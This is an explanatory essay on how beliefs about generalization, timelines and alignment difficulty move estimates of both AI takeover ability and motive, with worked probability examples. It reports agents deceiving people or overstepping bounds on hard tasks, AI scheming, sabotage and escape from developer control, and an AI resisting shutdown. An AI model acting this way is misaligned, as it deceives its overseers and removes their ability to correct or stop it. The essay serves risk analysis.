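# Beliefs that drive estimates of both AI takeover ability and AI takeover motive

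## Ability, motive and the beliefs that bear on both

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against humanity's will. People who estimate its probability usually divide the problem into two questions: could AI systems overpower humanity, and would they try? The answers are not independent, because some background beliefs affect both. For example, someone who changes their mind about how neural networks learn may have to revise both estimates.

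### Takeover ability and takeover motive

Takeover ability is whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried. Takeover motive is whether they would have goals that lead them to try. Neither implies the other. In most countries, the army has the ability to depose the government but no wish to do so. An AI that could break into any computer on Earth but wanted only to finish the jobs people gave it would resemble that army. A lone extremist may have the motive without the ability, and a small model that writes out a plan to seize the power grid but cannot get past a login page would resemble the extremist.

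An AI's ability to take over depends partly on how strong humanity's defences are. Takeover ability therefore covers both "means" and "opportunity", which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, distinguishes in its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Means are the harmful actions an AI could take, and opportunity is the chance that an attempt would succeed despite safeguards.

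In its study, METR assessed whether AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish or appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power (*Progress Report*, 2026).

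Other researchers make the same distinction using the terms "capability" and "propensity". *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in current models, treats both as necessary for humans to lose control of AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on capabilities, partly because research on propensities is still sparse. Where there is little direct evidence about motive, estimates of it depend more on general beliefs about how AI works.

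### What it takes for an AI to try

Goals that conflict with humanity's are not enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, listed the prerequisites in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and revised the list in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). The prerequisites fall into three categories.

- **Agency.** The AI can search over plans and choose between them. Its behaviour in the case at hand really does come from such planning, which does not follow from the mere ability to plan. It sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and its search takes in plans for gaining power.
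- **Motivation.** The AI cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to win power and then use it. An AI with five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from a conquest that takes a month.
- **Incentives.** The AI prefers its best takeover plan to its best alternative. This depends on how content it is with the alternative, how much it values having taken over, how much it dislikes the steps on the way, how likely it thinks success is, and how much it dislikes failure.

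An AI that becomes more confident of success may attempt a takeover even if its values stay the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI values carrying on as normal at 2, a successful takeover at 10 (after subtracting its dislike of the steps) and a failed attempt at −20. If it puts its chance of success at 50%, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so it carries on as normal. At 90%, an attempt is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, which is more than 2, so it attempts takeover. It switches at about 73%.

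So an AI's ability to take over can affect whether it decides to try. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on this link, because it assumes an AI that could take over very easily and by many routes. Such an AI has little risk of failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. If that assumption is weakened, the details of the AI's motives start to matter a great deal. A commenter on the 2024 post goes further and argues that even an easy takeover could be worse for the AI than lawful trade with people and other AI systems.

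### How an AI gets its skills and goals

Leading AI systems are built with deep learning. Developers run an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of connections in a large network until its outputs improve, rather than writing the rules of behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict mostly human text from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

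Developers then shape the base model's behaviour through post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples of good answers, and they also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The score may come from people's judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Because the score is given for behaviour in either case, a model that aims to help can earn the same score as one that aims at the score itself.

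Generalization is how a trained system behaves in situations unlike its training data. For example, a model trained on short programs may or may not be able to write long ones, and one that learned to be honest in brief chats may or may not stay honest while running a company's accounts for a month. Developers cannot include a real opportunity to take over the world in the training data, so any estimate of takeover motive depends on assumptions about generalization. Much of any estimate of takeover ability depends on them too.

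### Cruxes and shared cruxes

In the glossary of the online forum LessWrong, Bensinger, Raemon and gjm call one belief a crux for another if changing one's mind about the first would greatly change one's mind about the second. To adapt their example, someone who thinks it is raining would reconsider on learning that they were dreaming. Cruxes vary in strength, and a claim that is a crux for one person's estimate may make no difference to another's.

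A shared crux, as the term applies here, is a belief that passes three tests:

1. It is a claim about how the world works, and not a description of one AI system.
2. Changing it changes the estimate of takeover ability.
3. Changing it changes the estimate of takeover motive.

Many important beliefs don't bear on both ability and motive, or apply to only one system. The belief that defenders can patch software faster than attackers can find holes in it matters a lot to estimates of ability but doesn't affect estimates of motive. The belief that training on human approval teaches flattery affects estimates of motive but has little bearing on ability. The belief that a particular model sticks to its plans for weeks may bear on both, but it describes only that model.

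The size of a crux is how far it moves an estimate. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives an example for estimates of motive. Scheming means that an AI hides its real aims from its developers while it works towards them. For the first AI able to speed up alignment research tenfold, the post puts the probability of scheming at about 15%, down from the 25% or so that its author might have guessed in 2022. Part of the drop comes from a belief that pretraining continues to influence how an AI reasons, even through many steps. To bear on both ability and motive, this belief would also have to move the ability estimate, which is a separate question.

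### Correlation across worlds and links within a system

A world here is one complete way things might be. A person who is unsure whether capability arrives in sharp jumps might give 30% to worlds where it does and 70% to worlds where it does not. If ability and motive are both higher in the same worlds, they are correlated across worlds for that person. The covariance effect is the resulting change in the probability of having both at once. This correlation is separate from whether people who give high figures for ability also tend to give high figures for motive.

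Ability and motive can also be linked through a single trait of one system, such as persistent planning. An AI that holds to a plan for weeks can carry out a longer and more complicated takeover, and it is also more likely to care about results far enough in the future for power to be useful. Removing this trait would weaken both its ability and its motive.

A person may be unsure whether AI capability will jump sharply or rise smoothly. If it jumps, the first very capable AI meets unprepared defences, and its developers have had no slightly weaker AI on which to test their methods of giving it good goals. If it rises smoothly, both problems ease. This uncertainty makes the person's estimates of takeover ability and takeover motive move together, even if nothing inside the AI links the two. In either case, an engineer might make the system more able without changing its goals. The correlation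 disappears once the person learns which case is true, whereas a link within the AI would remain.

Experiments on a single model can reveal links between its ability and its motives. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from the Chinese company Alibaba with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, scores for misaligned motives were 18% to 33% higher; one model's score rose from 0.29 to 0.39. The reasoning versions also generally scored higher on harm-enabling capability, especially on acting autonomously. This is very direct evidence of a link, though the motive score only loosely measures wanting to take over. It averages five tendencies, including flattery of users, and the most significant was a bias in favour of AI interests. The link was also far from rigid, since overall risk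 did not simply follow capability across the study's 13 models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini was more prone to fail in simulated loss-of-control scenarios.

### Why risk rises with capability

The distinction between ability and motive helps clarify the common claim that more capable AI is more dangerous. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* identifies three mechanisms behind this claim. Redwood works on keeping AI under control even if its goals are bad.

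Redwood expects more capable AI to be better at opaque reasoning, meaning thought that leaves no readable trace, and to owe more of its skill to reinforcement learning on long tasks. Both make it likelier that an AI ends up working against its developers without their noticing or training it out. Because these traits also make the AI more capable, they mainly link ability and motive within a single system. It is also uncertain whether future AI will keep reasoning in legible text or move to internal signals that people cannot read, and Redwood thinks worlds with legible reasoning carry substantially lower risk. Illegible reasoning would help bad goals survive training and would also hide takeover attempts from monitors that might otherwise stop them. For someone unsure which way AI will develop, ability and motive are therefore also correlated across possible worlds.

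People also use capable AI more, give it more authority and check its work less. This alone raises AI's ability to take over but doesn't change its goals, so it isn't a connection of either kind. But anyone who suspects that companies quick to hand over authority will also be careless in training will expect ability and motive to be correlated across worlds, because both estimates are higher in worlds where companies are careless.

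Redwood's remaining mechanism is that capable AI is better at gaining power, which Redwood divides into three steps. While still working where the company put it, the AI can sabotage computer security or safety research more skilfully. It is also more likely to escape the company's control. After escaping, it would still have to outcompete humanity, which would take a very high level of capability. All three steps concern ability. They affect motive only through the incentives Carlsmith describes, because an AI that expects to win has more reason to try. This links ability to motive within a single system.

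Redwood tentatively guesses that severe misalignment becomes plausible (more than 5% likely) well before the overall danger is as bad as a 3% chance of takeover. If so, AI would tend to develop the motive for takeover before the ability, though this is less clear if AI keeps reasoning in legible text. If the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, Redwood puts the danger on a par with a 0.25% chance of takeover for AI that triples the pace of AI research, about 5% for AI that speeds it up tenfold, and 25% for AI just able to automate it fully. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain. They also combine ability and motive, so they don't show how much each contributes to the hundredfold rise.

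### Two hard cases

Beliefs about timelines are awkward to classify because they are claims about the world, but their effect depends on how a person frames the estimates. For example, if the question is whether a takeover happens by 2040, believing that AI able to do any remote job will exist by 2030 raises the estimates of both ability and motive, simply because such AI must exist before it can have either.

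A more useful approach is to fix a level of AI capability and ask about systems at that level whenever they appear. If they appear early, they are somewhat more able to take over, because societies have had fewer years to secure their computers and laboratories. Early arrival could make a motive to take over either more or less likely. Researchers will have had less time to learn how to give AI good goals, but AI that arrives soon will probably resemble current models, which METR found rely on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, and that makes bad goals easier to catch. Timelines are therefore probably a shared crux, but a weak one, and people may reasonably disagree about the direction of their effect.

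The belief that governments will respond well is too vague to test, because governments could respond in very different ways. If they mostly harden power grids, hospitals and laboratories, an AI's ability to take over falls, but its motive changes only to the extent that poorer odds deter it from trying. If they instead make developers hold back any model that fails a test of its goals, fewer badly motivated systems are released and defenders gain time, so the belief lowers both estimates. Even then, it depends on beliefs about how fast the danger will develop, because a government has some chance of responding well to a danger that grows over five years and much less chance against one that appears within a month.

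Three beliefs are more plausibly basic. The first concerns whether an AI's skills generalize to new situations more reliably than the values it learned alongside them. The second concerns whether capability will jump far above its earlier trend, with few or no intermediate systems for people to practise on. The third concerns whether pretraining on human text leaves an AI with roughly human values, and perhaps roughly human limits.

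## How a shared unknown changes the risk estimate

Multiplying an estimate of AI's takeover ability by an estimate of its motive is correct only if learning that AI had the ability would be no reason to revise the estimate of its motive. For someone who is unsure about one of these beliefs, it would be a reason, because both estimates depend on that belief. The product is then too low or too high.

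### Two equally likely worlds

Suppose a person thinks two worlds are equally likely. In World 1, AI has an 80% chance of having the ability to take over and a 60% chance of having the motive. In World 2, the chances are 20% and 10%. These numbers are invented. Within each world, ability and motive are independent, so an AI that has one is no more likely to have the other.

| | World 1 | World 2 | Average of the two worlds | Calculated from the average ability and motive |
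|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 80% | 20% | 50% | |
| Motive | 60% | 10% | 35% | |
| Both | 48% | 2% | 25% | 17.5% |
| At least one | 92% | 28% | 60% | 67.5% |

The true chance that AI has both the ability and the motive to take over is 25%, but multiplying the average ability by the average motive gives 17.5%. Multiplying the averages is like picking a world at random for the ability and then separately picking one for the motive. Half the time, this combines the ability from one world with the motive from the other, a pairing that exists in neither World 1 nor World 2.

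The chance that AI has ability, motive, or both falls from 67.5% to 60%, even though the chance that it has both rises. Ability and motive tend to occur together, so it is also more likely that AI has neither.

### The covariance formula

Let A be 1 if AI has takeover ability and 0 if it doesn't, let M be the same for motive, and let W be the world. The covariance of A and M is the chance of both minus the product of their separate chances, which here is 0.25 − 0.175 = 0.075. The law of total covariance splits it into two parts:

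Cov(A, M) = E[Cov(A, M | W)] + Cov(E[A | W], E[M | W])

E means an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term measures how far ability and motive still go together once the person knows which world they are in. It is zero in the example, so the second term, the correlation across worlds, accounts for the whole 0.075.

With only two worlds, the across-world term is the product of the two worlds' probabilities, the gap in ability and the gap in motive: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.075. If either gap is zero, the term is zero, so a belief that changes only the estimate of ability, such as how fast defenders can patch software, creates no correlation. The term also shrinks as the person becomes surer which world is the real one. At 95% confidence in either world, it falls to about 0.014.

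A link between ability and motive within a system raises the chance of both further. Suppose some AI systems plan persistently, and that this raises the chance of both to 55% in World 1 and 4% in World 2 without changing the separate chances of ability and motive. The first term is then 0.045, and the overall chance of both is 17.5% + 4.5% + 7.5% = 29.5%.

The share of the total in each term depends on how finely the person has described the worlds. If they have overlooked another unknown that affects both ability and motive, such as how careless AI companies are, its effect appears in the first term, as a link between ability and motive within a world, until they split the worlds further.

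### What new evidence does

Suppose the person finds evidence that is three times as likely in World 1 as in World 2. Their probability for World 1 rises from 50% to 75%. Their probability of takeover ability rises to 65%, of takeover motive to 47.5%, and of both from 25% to 36.5%.

The evidence might be a surprising leap in some skill rather than anything about motives. A person who treated it as evidence about ability alone would leave the estimate for motive at 35% and get a risk of 65% × 35%, or about 23%. This is lower than the 25% they should have started with.

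A shared unknown can also make the risk smaller than the product of the average ability and motive estimates. If the motive figures are swapped, so that motive is 10% in World 1 and 60% in World 2, the averages stay the same, but the chance of both is now 8% in World 1 and 12% in World 2, or 10% overall. The same evidence for World 1 still raises ability to 65%, but it now lowers the chance of both from 10% to 9%.

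Knowing that a belief affects both estimates isn't enough to tell whether uncertainty about it raises or lowers the combined risk estimate. That depends on the belief. For example, uncertainty about whether powerful AI will arrive early could lower the combined estimate, if early arrival raises ability but lowers motive.

### The same mistake in nuclear safety

Engineers who calculate the chance of nuclear accidents call this problem state-of-knowledge correlation. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described it in "Pitfalls in Risk Calculations" (1981).

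Imagine a reactor that has two pumps of the same model and loses cooling only if both fail. One pump's failure doesn't affect the other, but the engineers don't know the model's failure rate, which is the same for both pumps. They think there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%. The average is 1%, and squaring it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing both pumps. The correct figure is about 8 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case in which the rate is 9.1%.

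An earthquake that breaks both pumps is a physical cause, so the risk from it would remain even if the engineers knew the failure rate exactly. Analysts have to allow for both shared physical causes and uncertainty about the failure rate. Guidance from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, covers the effect of this shared uncertainty, called state-of-knowledge correlation, in calculations of plant risk. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tells analysts to consider that parts of the same type may fail together in an earthquake.

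The NRC also suggests a rough lower limit on the joint probability of several human errors in an accident sequence. Multiplying the errors' individual probabilities can produce a tiny number, so analysts should not use a figure below 1 in 100,000 to dismiss a sequence unless they have studied in detail how the errors depend on each other. One reason is that the calculation may have left out a shared cause, such as an operator falling ill.

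AI risk resembles the pumps only loosely. The two pumps share one failure rate, so the engineers' estimates for them are perfectly correlated, whereas AI ability and motive may depend on a shared belief to different degrees. Engineers can also consult failure records to see how uncertain they should be. There are no records of AI takeovers, so forecasters have to use judgement to estimate the gaps between worlds.

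### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to calculate AI takeover risk step by step is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems that have advanced skills, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier premises were true:

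1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Making versions that won't seek power against people's wishes is much harder than making versions that will but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
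6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith first published the estimate in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. Premise 3 is mainly about motive, premise 5 is mainly about ability, and premise 4 depends on both.

Because each figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true, the calculation already includes any correlation between them. In the two-world example, learning that AI has the ability makes World 1 80% likely and raises the chance of motive from 35% to 50%. The chance of ability times the chance of motive given ability is 50% × 50% = 25%, which is the correct answer. Adding a further correction for correlation would count it twice.

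The conditional figures are hard to estimate. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine how much the earlier premises, if true, would change their minds, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. To judge premise 5, for instance, a person must picture a world where alignment proved hard, companies deployed the systems anyway, and AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. In the two-world example, someone who forgot to update would use 35% for motive instead of 50% and get 17.5% again.

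Carlsmith's reasons suggest this could happen with premises 4 and 5. He doubts premise 4 partly because he expects plenty of warning shots, smaller failures that alert people to the danger. He doubts premise 5 most if AI improves slowly, which would also make warning shots more likely. If AI still causes a trillion dollars of damage, then either there were few warnings or people responded poorly to them, and both are reasons to expect the problem to grow. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this his 40% for premise 5 already reflects. At 60%, the total would be about 8%, and at 80%, about 10%.

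Carlsmith also tried low and high figures for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing each premise's probability at random from a range gave a narrower spread, but he notes that this missed some kinds of correlation. Six independent draws are rarely all high or all low. If one unknown affects the probabilities of several premises, such extreme combinations are much more common.

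Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, thought 5% was far too low. Using a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about AI, but Soares also objected to the method, arguing that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a figure near 50%. Six steps then tend to produce an answer near 1.5%, and three steps an answer near 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares's quick estimates for all six premises multiplied to about 69%, eight points lower than with three.

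His deeper objection was that the steps are correlated. If the first few unlikely steps have happened, some underlying cause probably favors all of them, so the later steps should then look much more likely.

Carlsmith replied that a good argument would include any such force as a separate premise. He suggested a fast takeoff, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, is right about AI in general. He added that how hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives seem largely unrelated as facts about the world, so the best candidates for a link between them were about whose judgement to trust. Such a link is a correlation across possible worlds, with no connection inside any AI system, and it shows that a shared unknown can be as broad as whether a whole school of thought is right.

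### The multiple stage fallacy

The general complaint about long chains of premises comes from Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six hurdles and given Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

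Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments of this kind. First, people update too little, or not at all, on the earlier stages, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make anything look unlikely. For example, to match the market, a forecaster would have had to give Trump about a 90% chance of clearing one remaining hurdle and an 80% chance of clearing the other, which would have sounded overconfident.

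Of the three errors, only the failure to update is a mistake about a shared unknown. Silver didn't know how strong a candidate Trump was, and Trump's strength affected his chances at every hurdle. If Trump cleared four hurdles, he was probably a strong candidate and therefore more likely to clear the rest. The other two errors can occur even when the stages have nothing in common.

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each probability in the estimate already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well. For example, the chance of the cryonics company going bankrupt excluded cases in which society had collapsed first. But he agreed that it is very hard to adjust for imagined successes as fully as for real ones,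 and said this was a reason to trust such predictions less.

A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay shows what full updating would take. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If both did go well, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. That would also make most of the later failures less likely, including a failure to develop revival technology. Full updating would mean looking for such reasons at each of Kaufman's roughly 30 steps, which would be daunting.

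Kaufman still defended the method. Businesses estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get past each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. He also argued that two failed examples don't show that the method usually fails. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith similarly pointed out that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. A forecaster in that discussion wrote that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overrate the chance that a dramatic event will follow from an early sign of it.

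Both sides accept that the multiplication is valid if the figures are properly conditional. They disagree about how well people can produce such figures, and neither a single election nor business forecasts settle that for AI. A business predicting sales can count thousands of past visitors, so its data already include the correlations, while someone estimating premise 5 has to imagine them.

A person can also name the shared unknown, estimate ability and motive separately in each possible world, and then average the results, as in the two-world example that gave 25%. This is easier than imagining a world in which four premises have come true. But it only accounts for the unknowns the person thinks to name, and the probabilities of the worlds are also guesses.

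### What "Dissolving AI Risk" assumed

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay that Bates posted under the name Froolow, argues that people who multiply a single estimate for each premise miss how much of the probability lies in low-risk worlds. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises but assuming that advanced AI would be built. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

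Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each one, a computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question, one respondent's answer to the next, and so on, and multiplied the answers together. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The headline figure was a geometric mean of 1.6%.

Low-risk worlds are common in the simulation because a single low answer makes the product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of about 1%, even if the last answer is 100%.

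But the simulation treats answers to different questions as independent. It can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about stopping a misbehaving AI, much as multiplying averages combines the ability of World 1 with the motive of World 2. If people who expect alignment to be easy also expect misbehaving AI to be easy to stop, low answers will cluster in fewer worlds. Suppose each of six answers has a 10% chance of being very low. Then 47% of worlds contain at least one very low answer if the answers are independent, but only 10% do if the very low answers always occur together. Bates acknowledges a similar problem in a side calculation based on Carlsmith's figures, which would break any correlation Carlsmith had intended.

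The survey offers weak evidence that the answers were correlated. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers. Among the 14 people who called themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Positive correlation would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap could also arise if respondents had in mind routes to catastrophe that the questions left out. The sample was also small. Bates considered the figures close enough to show that people's answers were consistent.

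The 1.6% also depends on the choice of average. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low risks much more weight than an ordinary average does. In the two-world example, it combines World 1's 48% and World 2's 2% into about 12%. With the motive figures swapped, it gives about 10%. The true chances of both ability and motive in these two cases are 25% and 10% respectively, so the geometric mean almost hides the effect of a shared unknown.

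Someone who doesn't know which world they are in needs the ordinary average to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. With independent draws, that average should be about the original 18.7%, so the simulation gives no reason to lower the overall estimate. Bates grants that the choice of average is debatable, and cares more about how widely the risk is spread. The essay's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the 1.6%, is to put more effort into finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, for example by studying whether alignment will turn out to be easy.

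### Many routes to ruin

Soares thinks that there are many separate routes to ruin and that humanity has to avoid all of them. He criticizes Carlsmith's argument for treating loss of control as a single chain of events that must all happen. Eli Lifland similarly worries, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that people may underestimate the risk if an argument is built around avoiding catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

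As an example of such an argument, Soares imagined someone who thinks that survival requires three things and gives them chances of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying these gives survival a chance of only 22.5%. This can go wrong in the same way as multiplying the steps to a bad outcome. If one unknown, such as how hard alignment is, affects all three, they are more likely to come true together, so 22.5% is too low unless the figures already allow for this. Carlsmith separately questioned whether survival requires all three, since a research community that isn't very competent could still solve an easy version of the alignment problem.

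The forecaster in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft observed a similar mistake in listing routes to ruin: several routes that each seem fairly plausible can make ruin look highly likely when it isn't. Routes that depend on the same unknown tend to be open or closed together, which is also why the chance of "at least one" fell from 67.5% to 60% in the two-world example.

If five independent routes to ruin each have a 20% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 67%. Now suppose that all five require alignment to be hard, which has a 50% chance. If it is hard, each route independently has a 40% chance, and if it is easy, none can happen. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of ruin falls to 46%. A sixth such route would raise it to only 48%, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 50%.

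The same goes for counting AI systems. If a hundred models each have an independent 1% chance of having bad goals, there is a 63% chance that at least one has them. But the 1% may instead be the chance that the training method all the developers use gives every model bad goals. The chance that at least one model has them is then still 1%, and if one does, all hundred do.

Many scenarios for AI ruin share the assumption that alignment is hard. In one, a company deploys a misaligned system because it is in a hurry, in another because the system passed its tests, and in a third because a rival was about to deploy one. All three depend on misaligned systems being much easier to build than aligned ones. Byrnes expects alignment to be very hard for a future kind of AI and, in *Foom & Doom 2*, traces several long-running disagreements about how AI will be developed and deployed to this one belief.

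A long list of routes to ruin can still justify confidence in ruin, but only for someone already confident in the assumption they share. Suppose two people in the five-route example agree on how dangerous each route would be if alignment were hard. The one who is 95% sure that alignment is hard estimates an 88% chance of ruin, while the one who thinks there is a 10% chance that it is hard estimates 9%.

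## Whether an AI's values generalize as far as its skills

An AI trying to take over would face many situations unlike anything in its training. If its skills still worked there but the values its developers tried to teach it did not, it could well have both the ability and the motive to take over. Some researchers expect this. Others think skills carry over less well than this view assumes, or that values carry over better.

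### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of the argument comes from Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that one developer's AI will eventually become good enough at physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the whole world, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. Humans likewise reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this change the "sharp left turn", and he expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same moment. His argument has four steps:

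1. One general way of solving problems works in every field, and many kinds of training lead to it.
2. Reality corrects mistaken beliefs and failed plans.
3. Nothing comparable corrects values.
4. Skills therefore carry over to new situations, and the intended values do not.

Soares compares general problem-solving to a well that an AI slides into once training brings it close enough. Sliding in doesn't determine the AI's goals. Being able to test a theory or plan a budget helps with both curing a disease and stealing a fortune, so getting better at these skills doesn't push an AI towards either goal.

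In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky explains why training corrects false beliefs but can fail to correct wrong goals. A network with a false belief makes worse predictions in training, so it gets a worse score and training changes it. But a network whose goal matches the developers' goal in every training example, and nowhere else, gets a perfect score, so training does not correct the goal.

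*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at Goodfire AI, argues that the difference between skills and values persists after training. Suppose flawed data has taught a model that the answer to a logarithm problem nearly always starts with 2. If the model uses such an answer in a simulation of a suspension bridge, the simulation goes wrong and the model tracks down the mistake. Now suppose that training meant to make the model nice has also taught it to make people dependent on it, because the raters liked flattery. This desire won't make a bridge simulation go wrong. The model may still notice it, but whether it tries to get rid of the desire depends on what else it wants.

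The same essay argues that sloppy training does less harm to skills than to values. If engineers mean to train a model on weather records and load Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model still learns something useful. Even a model that cheats on a test may become smarter by working out how to cheat. But a mistake in training meant to teach honesty may teach dishonesty instead.

Soares also expects growing skill to undo alignment that seemed to work. He imagines a company that trains an AI to follow instructions in video games, to let certain characters switch it off, and to answer moral questions correctly. This goes well until the AI can reason generally enough to work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. That reasoning then competes with its habit of accepting shutdown. Yudkowsky compares this with teaching 222 + 222 = 555 to a system that already understands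 arithmetic. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but he expects it to fail on new ones.

The argument is hard to test because Soares predicted that AI would do well on moral questions before the turn, so he doesn't count good results as evidence against it. He concedes that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of capability without a turn, but he can't say in advance which levels.

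### Two questions inside one belief

Accepting the whole argument raises estimates of both takeover ability and takeover motive. A takeover would require a mix of skills that no developer trains an AI to combine, perhaps including hacking, persuasion, logistics and weapons design. An AI with a general method could learn the skills it lacked. It could also notice that power is useful for almost any goal, and the values meant to restrain it would no longer do so.

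The opposite view is that networks learn many narrow heuristics, rules of thumb that work only in conditions like those in training. Such an AI might write excellent software and still fail at the first unfamiliar step of a takeover. Its faults would also be limited to particular situations, so it might flatter people in conversation and cheat on programming tests without pursuing a single long-term aim through both. It would then be less able to take over and less likely to have a coherent motive to do so.

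However, the argument combines the questions of whether skills carry over and whether the intended values do, which gives four possible worlds. The figures here are invented.

| World | Probability | Ability | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and values both carry over | 20% | 70% | 5% |
| Only skills carry over | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| Only values carry over | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Neither carries over | 20% | 10% | 20% |

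The average chance of ability is 40% and the average chance of motive is 24.5%. Multiplying them gives 9.8%, but the chance of both is about 13.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the world where only skills carry over. The chance of motive averages 38% in the two worlds where skills carry over and 11% in the other two, so ability and motive are correlated.

Someone who is certain that an AI's skills carry over, and unsure only about its values, gets no such correlation between ability and motive, because their probability of takeover ability is 70% whether or not the values carry over. The correlation arises when someone is unsure whether skills carry over and suspects that, if they do, values won't carry over as far.

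It would also vanish for someone who thinks that an AI good at generalizing will usually generalize what its developers meant as well. Suppose this person sees a 45% chance that skills and values both carry over and a 5% chance that only skills do. The probability of motive then averages 10.5% when skills carry over and 11% when they don't. The two people agree about how likely skills are to carry over, but learning that they do would raise the first person's estimate of motive and barely change the second's.

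### The evolution analogy

Soares and Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and in ancestral Africa it did so by making people enjoy food and sex. When people became able to reason about genes, they didn't adopt spreading them as a goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Their skills, however, carried over from hunting and toolmaking to space travel. Yudkowsky stresses that this is the only known case of a simple optimization process producing general intelligence.

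Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes pass to the next generation. But a brain learns much faster than evolution does. At two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in the 20 years evolution takes to make one. Once culture let people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than before.

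AI developers have no such wasted learning to recover. They already spend most of their computing power training one large model, rather than training and deleting billions of small ones. In Pope's view, human skills also became broad because culture kept widening what people could learn from. An AI would therefore need training data from a new field to become good at it, and human history gives no reason to expect a sudden burst of skill in every field at once. This argument lowers estimates of both ability and motive.

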